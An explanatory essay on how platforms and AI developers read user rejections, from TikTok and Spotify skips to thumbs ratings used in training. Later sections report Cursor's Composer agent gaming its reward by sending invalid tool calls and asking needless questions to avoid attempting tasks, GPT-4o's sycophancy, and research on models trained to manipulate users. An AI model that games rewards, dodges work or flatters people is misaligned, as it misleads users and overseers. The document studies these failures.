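TikTok may give lasting weight to a press, or the accounts that pressed "Not interested" may have had fewer videos on the topic to resume watching. In the first cooking test, an account that skipped saw about 32 cooking videos out of 200, while one that pressed the button saw nine or ten. The relapse phase may have begun with similar shares. Scarcity could also help explain why betting relapsed least, since new accounts saw only about three betting videos in 200. But fitness was just as rare for new accounts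 and relapsed nearly as often as cooking after skips, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give both kinds of account the same number of on-topic videos to watch before measuring their feeds.

Whether a relapse is a failure depends on whether the viewer still wants the refusal to stand. A relapse corrects an out-of-date refusal for someone who has started to enjoy recipes again, but it overrides a refusal that still matters to someone who gave up gambling and watches a few betting videos on a bad night. Both people produce the same log, a refusal followed by full views, so a platform can't distinguish them through better statistics on viewing alone.

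A platform could instead make undoing a refusal take about as much effort as making it. Skips take almost no effort, so later viewing can reasonably cancel them. "Not interested" is a deliberate choice, so the platform could require another one to reverse it, perhaps by asking someone who has started watching recipes again whether they want more. This rule has little downside if the button only returns a topic to its normal frequency, as it seemed to for cooking, because people would still see an occasional recipe and could change their minds. For betting, where even occasionally asking whether someone wants more could do harm, an editable list of past refusals would be safer.

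TikTok already behaves slightly this way, since button presses were harder to undo than skips. But a third of the runs with presses ended in a relapse, even though the accounts had done nothing to withdraw their refusals except watch videos.

### Telling the feed in plain language

People can distinguish "no betting videos, ever" from "no more recipes this month" in a sentence, but not with buttons. In October 2026 Facebook added a chatbot to "Your Algorithm", a control that already let people edit a list of topics the system had inferred they liked. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that people can now tell the chatbot what they want to see. Facebook says the main feed and Reels, its short-video feed, respond immediately.

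Facebook is also introducing follow-up questions. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", it may ask what they liked or disliked and let them answer in their own words. Their answers could prevent many of the mistakes that Mozilla's measure can't distinguish. A person who rejects the Trudeau clip could explain whether the problem is Trudeau, the presenter or politics in general.

A quick response to a user's instruction is easy to promise and fairly easy to check, but it is harder to tell whether the instruction still has an effect a month later. Meta's live tests of the similar system in *Shape Your Feed* found better relevance and sentiment, but they don't show how often the system followed a request not to see something once the person's behaviour began to contradict it.

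When people add a topic to their interests on Facebook, Meta gives it extra weight for a limited period, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. A new interest has no history of clicks or views, so it would otherwise be ranked below older ones. Once the extra weight ends, the ranking presumably depends on behaviour again. Someone who asks for documentaries but keeps watching comedies will probably be shown more comedies.

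A time limit is much harder to justify for topics that people remove. Facebook builds its list of interests from what people do in the app. Suppose someone removes car crashes from the list and then watches one to the end in horror. If the system treats the removal as a correction to its current estimate, that view could put car crashes back on the list, whereas a stored rule would keep them off until the person changed it. The system in *Shape Your Feed* is closer to a rule, because it removes poorly matching posts however engaging they might be. But it uses a language model to identify which posts the rule covers, and the model could miss a crash video titled "Dashcam highlights" or remove a motor race by mistake.

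Outside researchers could test what Facebook does by adapting the TikTok experiment. They would create two sets of accounts with the same history and, on one set, tell the chatbot to stop showing a topic. For several weeks, they would then watch every video on that topic shown to either set. If the feeds gradually became alike, the instruction would have lost its effect even though nobody had withdrawn it. On a third set, the researchers could ask for less of one narrow subject, such as crash videos, and count how many videos of motor races also disappeared.

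## What people mean when they skip, mute or block

Facebook asks follow-up questions to learn why people refuse an item, but platforms receive nearly all refusals without an explanation. Researchers have looked for the reasons in listening logs, written complaints, experiments and interviews, and have found many that have little to do with the item's subject.

### When people skip songs

Skipping is normal on music services. *The skipping behavior of users of music streaming services* (Montecchio, Roy and Pachet, 2020) found that Spotify users skip a quarter of songs within five seconds and play only about half to the end. Music Machinery's *the skip* (2014) gives a skipping rate of 51% on mobile devices and 40% on desktop computers. This gap suggests that skipping depends on more than the song, though some of the gap may come from differences between the people who use each device.

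Montecchio and colleagues analysed more than three billion skips of 100 popular songs. Skips surged about 3.5 seconds after a song moved from one section to another, such as from a verse to a chorus. That delay includes the time listeners take to decide and tap the button. Each song had its own pattern of skips, which stayed much the same across days and countries.

Donier (2020), in *The universality of skipping behaviours on music streaming platforms*, divided these patterns into three parts. If *λ*(*t*) is the rate at which people who are still listening skip at time *t*, then

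$$\lambda(t) = \frac{\lambda_0}{(\tau_0 + t)^{\alpha_0}} + \sum_m \lambda_m\, k(t - t_m) + \frac{\lambda_T}{(\tau_T + T - t)^{\alpha_T}}$$

The first term covers early skips, when people are deciding whether they want the song. By 20 seconds, it has fallen to less than a tenth of its value at two seconds. The second term adds a burst of skips after each musical event, where $t_m$ is the time of the event and *k* sets the shape of the burst. The third covers the rise in skips as the song nears its end at time *T*. The other symbols set the size and steepness of each term.

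The bursts had much the same shape across genres, for free and paying users, and whether or not Spotify had recommended the song. Donier suggests that people lose track of time during a continuous passage and that an abrupt change makes them notice it again. If so, a skip just after the chorus begins may show only that the listener's attention had returned. A skip in the last ten seconds is even weaker evidence of dislike, because the person has heard almost the whole song.

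People also skip songs they like. *Why People Skip Music?* (Meggetto, Revie and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone may skip a favourite because they have just heard it elsewhere. In earlier work, the same researchers sorted listening sessions into four types: "listener", "skipper", "listen-then-skip" and "skip-then-listen". The length of the session, the time of day and the kind of playlist all influenced the type. In a skip-then-listen session, the person seems to be rejecting songs until one suits the moment. A listen-then-skip session may reflect a change of mood or boredom with the playlist.

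Averages can hide these patterns. In the Spotify logs from *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (2019), the skip rate is about the same at every position in a session, as it would be if sessions that start with skips and sessions that end with them cancelled each other out. Longer sessions have higher skip rates, but this may be partly because people who skip get through more songs in the same time.

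The type of session should change how much a system learns from a skip. In the earlier Bayesian example, one skip lowered the probability that a user liked a song from 70% to 50%. If someone in a "skipper" session skips 80% of the songs they like and 90% of those they dislike, one skip lowers the probability from 70% to only 67%. If someone in a "listener" session skips 5% of the songs they like and 40% of those they dislike, one skip lowers it to 23%.

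Meggetto and colleagues also trained a model to predict skips on Spotify, and found that listeners' recent behaviour was more useful than information about the song or the listening context. This supports the idea that many skips reflect how someone is listening at the time. But none of these studies asked listeners why they skipped, so the reasons remain guesses.

### Dislikes with written reasons

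Written complaints are far rarer than skips but easier to interpret. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail*, collected about 1,000 from users of Tencent News, a Chinese app that recommends videos. They sorted the complaints into three groups:

- the video showed negative events, was vulgar or conflicted with the viewer's values,
- it was too dull to hold the viewer's interest, or
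- it contained disturbing images.

In one case, the app recommended a video of people barbecuing rabbits to someone who liked videos about food and animals. The viewer called it cruel and said watching it made them physically uncomfortable. A system that responded by removing food videos would have wrongly inferred that the viewer disliked food videos in general.

The full dataset contains about 320,000 interactions, almost none with a stated reason. Chen and colleagues counted any view of less than 30% of a video as negative, had the language model GPT-4o assign each negative view to a category, and then checked the labels by hand. A human checker can confirm that a video is gruesome, but not that this is why a particular viewer left. The categories also don't cover viewers who had already seen the video or were short of time.

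The researchers used the data to train a system that predicts whether someone will dislike a video and why. When they deployed it, fast skips fell by 9.4%. This is good evidence that the system can predict skips, but it could do so even if many of its explanations were wrong.

### Songs that match but don't fit

Professional judges can record a reason each time they reject something. Feed.fm, which supplies licensed music to other companies' apps, finds similar songs by comparing embeddings of their audio. In *Nearest but Not Dearest* (Sandler, 2026), four of the company's curators judged 1,200 of these matches, three for each of 400 starting songs, and rejected 38%.

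About 55% of the rejections were for sound, because the style, tempo or mood didn't match. Another 37% were for context, most often because the match was holiday music or in the wrong language. For example, the system matched a modern electro-funk song with a Christmas standard that had similar warm horns and rhythm. The embedding had correctly found a similar sound, but the song was still unsuitable. The curators marked the remaining 8% of rejections as "other".

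The two kinds of rejection need different repairs. For context, Feed.fm added rules that use information such as a song's language to remove unsuitable candidates before ranking. For sound, it trained an adjustment to the embeddings with this loss:

$$\text{loss} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(s, a) - d(s, r) + 0.2\bigr)$$

Here *s* is the starting song, *a* is a match the curators accepted, *r* is one they rejected for its sound, and *d* is the distance between two adjusted embeddings. Training moves the rejected song away until it is at least 0.2 further from the starting song than the accepted one is.

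The Christmas song and the electro-funk song matched in their horns and rhythm. If Feed.fm had used the Christmas song as *r*, training would have pushed it and other songs with those features away from the electro-funk song. A rule about Christmas songs avoids this, but it doesn't prevent matches that are too slow.

A month later, with both repairs in place, the curators rejected 29% of matches. Context rejections fell from 169 to 120, and all other rejections fell from 289 to 226. Feed.fm introduced the repairs together, so Sandler can't say how much each contributed to the drop. The second round also used the starting songs that had supplied the training data, and the curators' judgements were not blind.

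Curators also agreed more readily about context than about sound. Two curators judged the same 134 matches and disagreed about 36, and three quarters of those disagreements concerned sound. Nobody has tested whether Feed.fm's listeners share the curators' opinions. But if a listener skips a Christmas song in March, the skip alone doesn't show whether the system's rules or its embeddings should change.

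### Blocks aimed at a person

A block can have even less to do with a post's subject, because people often react to who posted it. Kaiser, Vaccari and Chadwick (2022) showed this in *Partisan Blocking*, using two online experiments with 968 German social media users. Each participant thought of a left-wing or right-wing friend, then saw a mocked-up post in which that friend shared a false news story about housing or education. They then rated on a six-point scale whether they would block or unfollow the friend.

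Participants were more willing to do so when the friend's politics differed from their own. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations, or about half a point on the scale. It came entirely from left-wing participants, for whom it was 0.63 standard deviations, while right-wing participants treated both kinds of friend alike. The story's implausibility had a smaller effect, of 0.29 standard deviations. Participants found the story about equally credible whoever shared it, so credibility can't explain why they treated the friends differently.

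The stories were the same for both kinds of friend, so a system that treated a block as a rejection of housing news would be wrong. However, the experiment measured only intentions, and the average rating was 2.1, so most people were reluctant to cut off a friend at all.

In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) measured real blocks. In 2020, they had realistic accounts follow 2,010 politically active users. The accounts openly supported the Democrats or the Republicans and retweeted matching news sources, and each user was randomly assigned a follower from their own side or the other. Users were about 12 times as likely to block an opponent as an ally, and the estimates imply block rates of about 6% for opponents and 0.5% for allies.

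A second experiment, in 2022, added politically neutral accounts. Users were about four times as likely to block an opponent as a neutral account, or roughly 9% compared with 2%, and they blocked allies about as rarely as neutral accounts. (The paper gives 2,003 users for this experiment, but its statistics imply about 4,000 observations.)

Users may have blocked some of these accounts because of what they retweeted. In both experiments, Democrats blocked opponents at a higher rate than Republicans did, and the Republican accounts had shared lower-quality and more toxic material. To remove the influence of posts, Martel and colleagues showed 606 Twitter users a profile with no posts and asked what they would do if it followed them. The users were still about three times as likely to say they would block an opponent as a neutral account.

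The researchers also asked people why. Across this survey and a similar one, 96 people chose to block the account. Of the nine reasons offered, 27% chose the most common, which was never wanting to see what the account posted. Only 5% chose never wanting the account to see their own posts. Martel and colleagues conclude that people mainly use blocking to control their feeds. That is a strong conclusion to draw when only about 26 people gave the most common reason and nearly three quarters of those who blocked gave a different main reason.

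As Martel and colleagues acknowledge, people's responses to a follow from a harmless-looking stranger also reveal little about blocks made for safety. Someone who blocks a stalker or a former partner may share all of that person's interests. Two keen gardeners who block each other after a quarrel may both still want gardening posts.

A platform should therefore hide the blocked account and infer very little about the user's interest in the topics it covers. These motives may also help explain why X gives a block less weight than a mute. Kaiser and colleagues warn that blocking political opponents already cuts people off from the accurate information those opponents share. A model that learned to hide other accounts with the same politics would make this worse, even though it might predict further blocks quite well.

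The evidence on mutes is thinner. In another survey, Martel and colleagues asked 3,057 people what kinds of content would lead them to mute, block or unfollow someone. Democrats were more likely to name false, nasty or hateful posts, and Republicans to name "woke" posts or ones that doubted the existence of God. Because the survey covered all three acts together, it can't show whether people mute and block for different reasons.

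### Refusals meant for the algorithm

People also reject content to change what they see next. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 people, most of them young users of Chinese platforms, and sorted their behaviours into three kinds. Six were explicit feedback. Nine were "intentional implicit feedback", meaning ordinary acts that people perform because they expect the system to learn from them. The other 13 were ordinary use with no such purpose.

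Twenty-one people used "Not interested", the most common explicit act, and 20 deliberately ignored or swiped past posts. Three had reported something and two had blocked someone, but only when content was offensive or otherwise provoked a strong reaction. These are the numbers of people who mentioned each act, not how often they did it.

People pressed "Not interested" on posts that were advertisements, were of poor quality or didn't interest them. Some also pressed it on things they liked in moderation, because their feeds had become repetitive. One said that marking many similar posts brought in more unusual ones. These users had seen enough for now, so a system that recorded a lasting dislike would be wrong.

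Others avoided the button for reasons unrelated to their own tastes. One woman swiped past posts instead because she worried that a post many people marked "Not interested" might not reach those who needed it. Twelve people had stopped using an app or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or stopped matching their interests. One did so after his feed filled with AI because he had watched a couple of videos about OpenAI. He was deliberately rejecting what the app showed him, but the platform had no rejected item to record.

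Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021), in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, heard similar accounts from 40 people recruited on Reddit. Most usually did nothing about bad recommendations, but some were careful about what they clicked. One person, who had no cat, avoided searching for cat food for a friend. Another deliberately chose the opposite of an unwanted recommendation, so that the system would infer that they preferred MSNBC to Fox News. The system could then overestimate their interest in MSNBC, since they may want less Fox News without wanting much MSNBC.

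The same person described a false dislike on Pandora, where giving a thumbs-down to a band's cover of someone else's song could remove the whole band from the playlist. Pandora had a separate way to reject just the track, but it was hard to find.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether beliefs about an algorithm cause people to behave differently, which interviews can't show. They built a music player and gave participants different information about how its algorithm learned, and different incentives to care about later recommendations. They conclude that people commonly adapt their behaviour to shape what they will see. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did this on real platforms, and some said they ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it.

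Most methods for learning from skips assume that a skip is candid, reflecting only what the person wants at that moment. In the earlier example, a listener who valued the rest of a song at 1 and the next song at 0 skipped 27% of the time under the choice formula. But suppose the listener believes that playing the song to the end will bring ten more like it, each worth −0.2 because they will be repetitive. Letting it play is then worth −1, and the probability of a skip rises to 73%. A system that assumed candour would infer that the listener disliked a song they were enjoying.

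More data from the same listener would only reinforce the mistake. Retraining may not fix it either, because people change their behavior based on how they think the system works. If users heard that a service now ignored skips and relied on the dislike button, some would start pressing dislike on songs they just wanted to hear less often, and the button would become a weaker sign of dislike.

Nearly half of the participants said they sometimes skipped strategically, but those skips could still be a small share of their total, so treating every skip as strategic would be an overreaction. Reading a skip as "not now" is a reasonable compromise, since it gives the strategic listener a break from similar songs without recording a dislike.

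### Whether rejecting mirrors choosing

Even an honest rejection may not be the reverse of a choice. The psychologist Eldar Shafir tested this in *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993). In his best-known problem, participants decided a custody case between two parents. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems.

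Some participants chose which parent should get custody, and 64% of them picked Parent B. Others chose which parent should be denied custody, and 55% of them also picked Parent B. The two figures add up to 119%, but they would add up to about 100% if rejecting were the opposite of choosing. Shafir suggested that people look for reasons in favour when they choose and reasons against when they reject, and that Parent B offered more of both.

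This would matter for any feed that offers both a like and a dislike button. A comedian with brilliant jokes and some cruel ones might collect more likes and more dislikes than a bland one, even if the viewers all had the same tastes. A system that subtracted dislikes from likes would produce a score that depended partly on which button people were considering.

The effect has not replicated well. In *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021), Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two gave results like Shafir's, two gave the opposite and four showed no effect, and the average effect was almost exactly zero.

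Their results better fitted a different explanation, that people give more weight to the differences between options when they choose than when they reject. Suppose 80% of people choose song A over song B. When asked which to reject, perhaps only 70% would reject B. Rejections would then indicate the same preference as choices but give weaker evidence for it, so a system that gave both the same weight would be overconfident in what it inferred from rejections. However, people in these experiments compared two written descriptions, while someone skipping through a feed judges one item at a time and often doesn't know what comes next.

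## Rejections as a training signal for AI assistants and agents

A person who dislikes an AI assistant's answer can press a thumbs-down button, but far more often they ask again. Developers can treat either act as a rejection and train the assistant on it. Training changes the answers everyone gets, so misreading one person's rejection can affect other users.

The table lists the main equivalents of a skip, with two explanations for each.

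| Act | The answer was at fault | Something else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a request | It missed the point | The person wants another version |
| Rephrasing a request | It misunderstood a clear request | The first request left something out |
| Regenerating an answer | It was poor | The person wants several to compare |
| Stopping an answer midway | It was going wrong | The person already has what they need |
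| Undoing an edit | It broke something | The person changed their plan |
| Ignoring a suggestion | It was wrong | The person was still thinking |
| Thumbs-down | It was wrong or unhelpful | It was right but unwelcome |

In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted some of these acts in 40,000 sampled sessions with a popular Chinese assistant: 10,337 repeats, 4,773 rephrasings, 199 complaints, 187 dismissals and only 65 presses of the dislike button. Users repeated or rephrased a request about 230 times for every dislike. The gap makes sense because asking again may get them a better answer, while pressing dislike does almost nothing for them.

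They also counted 756 "skims", in which the person replied too quickly to have read the answer. A reply counted as a skim if it arrived within 30 seconds and took less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer, or 15 seconds for a 100-character answer.

Hong and colleagues based these rules on what people did around the time they pressed dislike, and a language model checked the matches. The rules are therefore reasonable guesses about people who press dislike, but most people never do. Someone who replies after five seconds may have found what they needed in the first line. The assistant also offers role-play and casual chat, where sending the same message twice may be part of the fun.

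The count leaves out people who give up. In a separate sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83% of the conversations ended right after a poor attempt to fix the problem. A conversation that ends because the answer was perfect looks the same in the log.

### When the request was the problem

Suppose that 20% of first requests leave out something important. People rephrase 60% of those, and they rephrase 10% of clear requests because the answer was poor. Out of 1,000 requests, 120 rephrasings then follow an unclear request and 80 follow a clear one. A developer who labelled all 200 answers as bad would mostly be penalising the assistant for failing to guess. (These numbers are invented.)

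*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined negative feedback in two public collections of chats. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare models, and WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. Requests that led to negative feedback were slightly worse written than average in LMSYS but not in WildChat, so unclear writing explains at most some rejections. Refusals by the assistant explain few rejections, since less than 3% of answers in every group were refusals.

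A well-written request can also omit something that matters to the person. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe was a good answer to the original request, so if training treats it as a bad one, the assistant may start giving vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

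Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each piece of negative feedback from real chats should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Only 47.9% was classified that way, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of the classifications. About half of these rejections therefore reveal something about one person, and would be more useful for personalising that person's answers than for training a shared model.

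Finding the feedback is also difficult. Liu, Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4o-mini to pick out the messages in full conversations that contained feedback. Only 61% of the messages it picked contained feedback, and it found only 36% of all the messages that did. A training set built this way has many wrong labels even if the feedback is interpreted correctly.

### What people think the thumbs are for

Thumbs buttons avoid the problem of detecting rejections, but people disagree about what the buttons are for. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 eBay users as they tried a prototype feedback tool, and asked 24 eBay employees to assess the feedback tools in existing products.

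Users in a study by Frik and colleagues readily chose the thumbs buttons to report an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. When asked to imagine something more serious, such as a harmful answer, some looked for a "report" option or customer support instead. Some thought the buttons only recorded a vote and didn't expect a chance to explain.

People also disagreed about whether the thumbs rated an item or the whole feature, even when the feature had produced only one item. Someone who resents having AI in a shopping app might therefore press thumbs-down on a good product description.

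The interviews were too few to show how common any of this is, and all the participants were eBay users aged 36 to 70. But their response to serious harms is a particular worry for training, because if people report the worst answers through another channel, a model trained on thumbs ratings will learn much less about dangerous answers than about dull ones.

### How a rejection enters training

The standard way to train a reward model requires pairs of answers. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training minimises

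$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here *x* is the request, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer and *r* is the reward model's score. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

A thumbs-down usually applies to a single answer, with nothing to compare it to. One solution is to train a reward model on single labels, as Meta did with heart reactions. Another is to do without a reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a loss that trains the assistant directly on separate good and bad examples. (The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses.) It starts by measuring how much more likely the new version of the assistant is to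 give an answer than the old version was:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss for each example is then

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\bigl[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\bigr] & \text{for a good answer} \\ \lambda_U\bigl[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\bigr] & \text{for a bad answer} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the new version has drifted from the old one overall. The two *λ*s weight the good and bad examples, and *β* sets how quickly the loss levels off.

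Suppose *β* is 0.1, $z_0$ is 0 and both weights are 1. A bad answer whose probability hasn't changed has a loss of 0.5. If *r* falls to −10, the loss falls to 0.27. For a 300-word answer, an *r* of −10 means each word is only about 3% less likely.

Training stops pushing a bad answer down once it has become very unlikely, because the slope is then close to zero, as with Google's "not-to-recommend" loss. But KTO also gives little weight to a bad label on an answer that training has made much more likely. At an *r* of 60, such a label has about 1% of the influence it has at 0. This helps if the label is a mistake, such as an accidental press, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also make the model ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

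KTO can work with very unequal numbers of good and bad examples. If there are ten bad examples for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good example 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. In one test, KTO still did better than DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs, after they discarded 90% of the good examples. Their labels came from existing comparison datasets, so the result shows that KTO can learn from unpaired labels but doesn't establish that real users' clicks provide good labels.

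### Whether complaints improve the model

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested KTO on feedback from real chats. They also tried using what people said in their feedback, not only whether they were pleased. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to the requests that had led to complaints, either from scratch or after seeing the complaint, and the researchers trained smaller models on these answers. The table shows the scores of one of these models, Vicuna-7B, after training on WildChat.

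| Training | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (long, complex requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on positive and negative feedback | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to rejected requests | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on answers that used the complaint gave the best result on short questions and the worst on complex requests. The drop was larger for another model, Mistral-7B, which scored 31.8 on WildBench after this training and 56.2 after training on new answers to random requests.

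Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. This is plausible because the training method pairs a person's first request with an answer that takes their second into account. For example, the model might be trained to answer a plain request for pasta with a vegan recipe.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues counter that complaints are useful, but that automated judges fail to detect the resulting improvement in answers. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real chats, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

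They then asked a strong language model to pick the better of the two revisions in the real cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose that revision 34% of the time when the large model had written both, and 54% of the time when the small model had. If judges often prefer the uncorrected answer, tests that rely on them will underestimate the value of feedback.

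This is a serious problem for evaluation, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. A model that has read a complaint will address it more often than one that hasn't. On real chats, the automated check of whether a revision fixed the problem also agreed poorly with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback improves the answer it refers to, while Liu and colleagues tested whether it improves a model's answers to other people. Both can be right, because it is much easier to see what a complaint means for the conversation it came from than for other conversations.

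### Cursor's price for a rejected suggestion

Code editors provide a more convenient signal, because people accept or reject suggestions as part of their work. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the feature on these acceptances and rejections.

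A wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In the company's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the probability of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will make a suggestion only above that threshold. For a threshold of *t*, the rewards would be 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one. The choice of 25% implies that one useful suggestion is worth three unwanted interruptions, a judgement about programmers' time that cannot be derived from logs. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

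Cursor deploys each new version, collects responses to it and trains again, in a cycle of about two hours. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the version released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Together these figures imply that people accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Suppose the old version made 1,000 suggestions and people accepted 300. The new one would make 790, and people would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487, so nearly all the suggestions that disappeared would be ones people didn't want. The company hasn't published the actual acceptance rate, but if the 28% is a relative increase, the number accepted stays about the same whatever the rate was.

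This is a good result for training on rejections, but it depends on a narrow setting in which a programmer sees one short suggestion and decides within seconds whether to use it. Even there, the system needs a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system that records a rejection if the programmer hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who takes 11 seconds to check a long suggestion is therefore recorded as rejecting it. When the model makes no suggestion, it also gets no response to learn from, so the hot stove effect can apply to kinds of suggestion it has stopped making.

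### Avoiding rejection by attempting less

Cursor has since applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code for a programmer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a newly trained version every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and people sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

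During this training, Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the formatted instructions it sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

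Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) points out that researchers already knew about this kind of behaviour from simulations, whereas Composer developed it while working for real users.

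Both problems follow from the relative sizes of the rewards and penalties. If a good edit earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1 and a question earns 0, the expected reward for attempting a task with a probability *p* of success is 2*p* − 1. Asking a question is then better on every task with less than a 50% chance of success, even if the request is clear. If a needless question earns −0.3 instead, the threshold falls to 35%. Cursor's Tab model uses the same incentive on purpose, because silence is often the right choice for autocomplete, but it is a poor choice for an agent that someone has asked to do a job.

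A penalty on rejection therefore also rewards a system for never being in a position to be rejected. The number of rejections is

$$\text{rejections} = \text{tasks} \times P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks, attempts 900 and has 20% of its attempts rejected, which makes 180 rejections. That total falls to 135 if the agent improves until only 15% of its attempts are rejected, or if it doesn't improve but attempts only 675 tasks. The number of accepted tasks rises from 720 to 765 in the first case but falls to 540 in the second.

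Dividing rejections by attempts doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that drops its hardest tasks will have a lower rejection rate on the rest, and more of its edits will survive. The two improvements in Composer's A/B test would therefore be more convincing alongside a count of the tasks it completed. A developer also has to judge whether a question from the agent was needed, for instance by checking whether the answer changed what the agent did.

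In a similar case, Meta trained models to earn heart reactions, which people often leave at the end of a conversation. These models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A model can learn to ask too many or too few questions, depending on which behaviour the reward favours.

### Thumbs data and the sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

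The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

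OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test that removed only the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from it. The update also changed how the model used memories of past conversations, and OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's checks failed. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs data, so the company was partly checking the model with the same kind of feedback it had used in training. A model that has learned to please people will do well on such a check whether or not it is helping them.

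*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Penalizing thumbs-down can also teach a model to flatter users. Suppose that 5% of people press thumbs-down when the assistant points out a flaw in their business plan, and 1% do when it praises the plan. A model trained only to avoid thumbs-down would learn to praise the plan instead of pointing out the flaw.

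*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that had the potential to disempower people, for example by distorting their beliefs or replacing their own judgement. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than the overall average. People may rate these conversations highly because they were comforting or decisive, and any harm would appear only later. The comparison covers only people who chose to give a rating, and it doesn't show that training on the ratings caused Claude's behaviour.

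### Models that learned whom to mislead

Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had explored how extreme the effects of this kind of training could be. The researchers repeatedly trained small language models with KTO on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models.

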